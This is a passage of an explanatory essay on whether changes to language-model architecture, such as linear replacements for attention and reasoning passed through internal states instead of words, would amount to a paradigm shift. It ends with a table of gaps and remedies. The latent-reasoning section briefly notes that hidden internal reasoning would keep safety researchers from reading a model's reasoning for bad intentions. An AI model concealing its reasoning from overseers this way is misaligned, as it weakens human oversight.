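A world model that a language model uses as a tool would add to the existing recipe. A paradigm shift would require leading systems to get their general knowledge from something other than predicting raw text and images. JEPA is a borderline case because it still learns by prediction, usually with transformers, but it predicts the network's own representations of its input.

### The cost of attention

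Replacements for attention have gone further than replacements for any other central part of the recipe. A linear alternative stores earlier text in a table S of fixed size. For each token the network computes a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers, and updates the table:

S ← S + v·kᵀ

To look something up, it multiplies S by a query q. If q matches one key and has nothing in common with the others, the result is that key's value. The work per token doesn't depend on the length of the text, so doubling the text only doubles the total work. But a table with d columns can hold at most d keys without interference, and a long text has far more tokens than that. Bahdanau and his colleagues introduced attention to remove much the same bottleneck.

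Many designers therefore combine the two methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from late 2025, use three linear layers for every layer of full attention. This reduces the growing record of earlier tokens by about three quarters, though the remaining attention layers still compare every pair of tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 2026 model that *Replay on Demand* (2026) cites, mixes attention with Mamba layers, which also have fixed-size memory.

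The Chinese company MiniMax instead went back to full attention. Its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, used full attention in only one layer out of eight, but M2, released that October, used it in every layer. The company's engineers explained that hybrids had done well on standard tests but then showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. DeepSeek has also kept attention, in its compressed form, which uses fewer computing resources.

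The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a transformer-like model will still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027, with Frankle betting that one will. Judging by what companies have published, Frankle is well ahead so far, but he can't be certain because OpenAI doesn't disclose the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. The two could also disagree about whether a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers is "transformer-like".

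The working definition is hard to apply to hybrids for the same reason. If leading systems dropped attention completely, that would clearly be a shift. As long as they need some attention layers for exact recall, attention is used less but has not been fully replaced.

### Reasoning without words

When a reasoning model finishes a step, its last layer holds thousands of numbers. The model uses them to choose a token, and the next step starts from that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A layer of 7,000 16-bit numbers could carry 112,000 bits, although much of that would probably be useless. Later steps can also use stored activations from earlier steps, but each layer has access only to those from the corresponding layer. A result computed in the last layer can therefore reach the first layer only as a token. In the discussion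 of Byrnes's argument, one participant suggested removing this restriction by letting the first layer read the last layer's previous output.

This is one form of latent reasoning. "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, places it in March 2027. That month, a fictional leading company lets its models pass rich internal states from step to step instead of words, which helps speed up its research. The date hasn't arrived, and published recipes such as DeepSeek's still train models to write out their reasoning.

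Research results are mixed. In December 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, trained a version of GPT-2 to feed its last internal state back in as its next input. It scored 97% on a set of logic puzzles, compared with 78% for a version that wrote out its steps. On grade-school mathematics it scored 34%, compared with 43%, though it used fewer steps. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeats a block of its layers as many times as a problem requires. It did better on reasoning tests when allowed more repetitions.

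Training is the main obstacle. If each step needs the internal state from the step before, the steps have to run in order, as they did in recurrent networks. Latent reasoning of this kind gives up the transformer's parallel training, so it has to improve reasoning enough to justify the lost speed. The outcome also matters to safety researchers, who can't check a model for bad intentions by reading its reasoning if that reasoning happens in internal states.

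Models that reasoned in internal steps instead of written ones would still use attention, learn through prediction and small weight changes, and have frozen weights after training, so the change would not be a paradigm shift under the working definition. Chollet and his colleagues could reasonably call it one, since they consider long written reasoning as important as the transformer.

### What would decide each case

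A remedy for one gap can also reduce the need to fix another. If a linear replacement for attention made prompts of a billion tokens affordable, a model could reread years of its own work, and much of the demand for continual learning might disappear. Replacing attention would then be the paradigm shift. Patel would have been right about which gap mattered but wrong about the remedy, which someone worried only about computing costs would have predicted. For each of the five gaps, companies are also trying a rival remedy that would keep the central parts of the recipe.

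| Gap | Inferred remedy | Rival remedy | Observation that would decide | Would the inferred remedy be a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Weight updates after release | Long prompts, notes and regular new releases | Over months in the same job, whether a system with notes improves as much as one with changing weights | Yes, if leading systems adopt it |
| Sample efficiency | Agents that learn from their own experience | More simulated tasks and better in-context learning | Whether models trained on checkable tasks learn an unfamiliar job, with no simulator, from as little practice as people need | Yes, if it replaces text prediction or frozen weights |
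| World models | Predicting abstract descriptions and planning with them | Language models trained on more video and simulations | Which succeeds more often at long, unfamiliar tasks after the same amount of robot practice | Arguable, since it still learns by prediction |
| Cost of attention | Linear layers with a fixed-size memory | Compressed or selective attention | Whether a model with no attention layers matches the best transformers at recall and reasoning over long texts | Yes, if attention goes completely; hybrids are borderline |
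| Limits of written reasoning | Passing internal states from step to step | Longer or better written reasoning | Whether latent reasoning wins at full scale for the same training cost | No |
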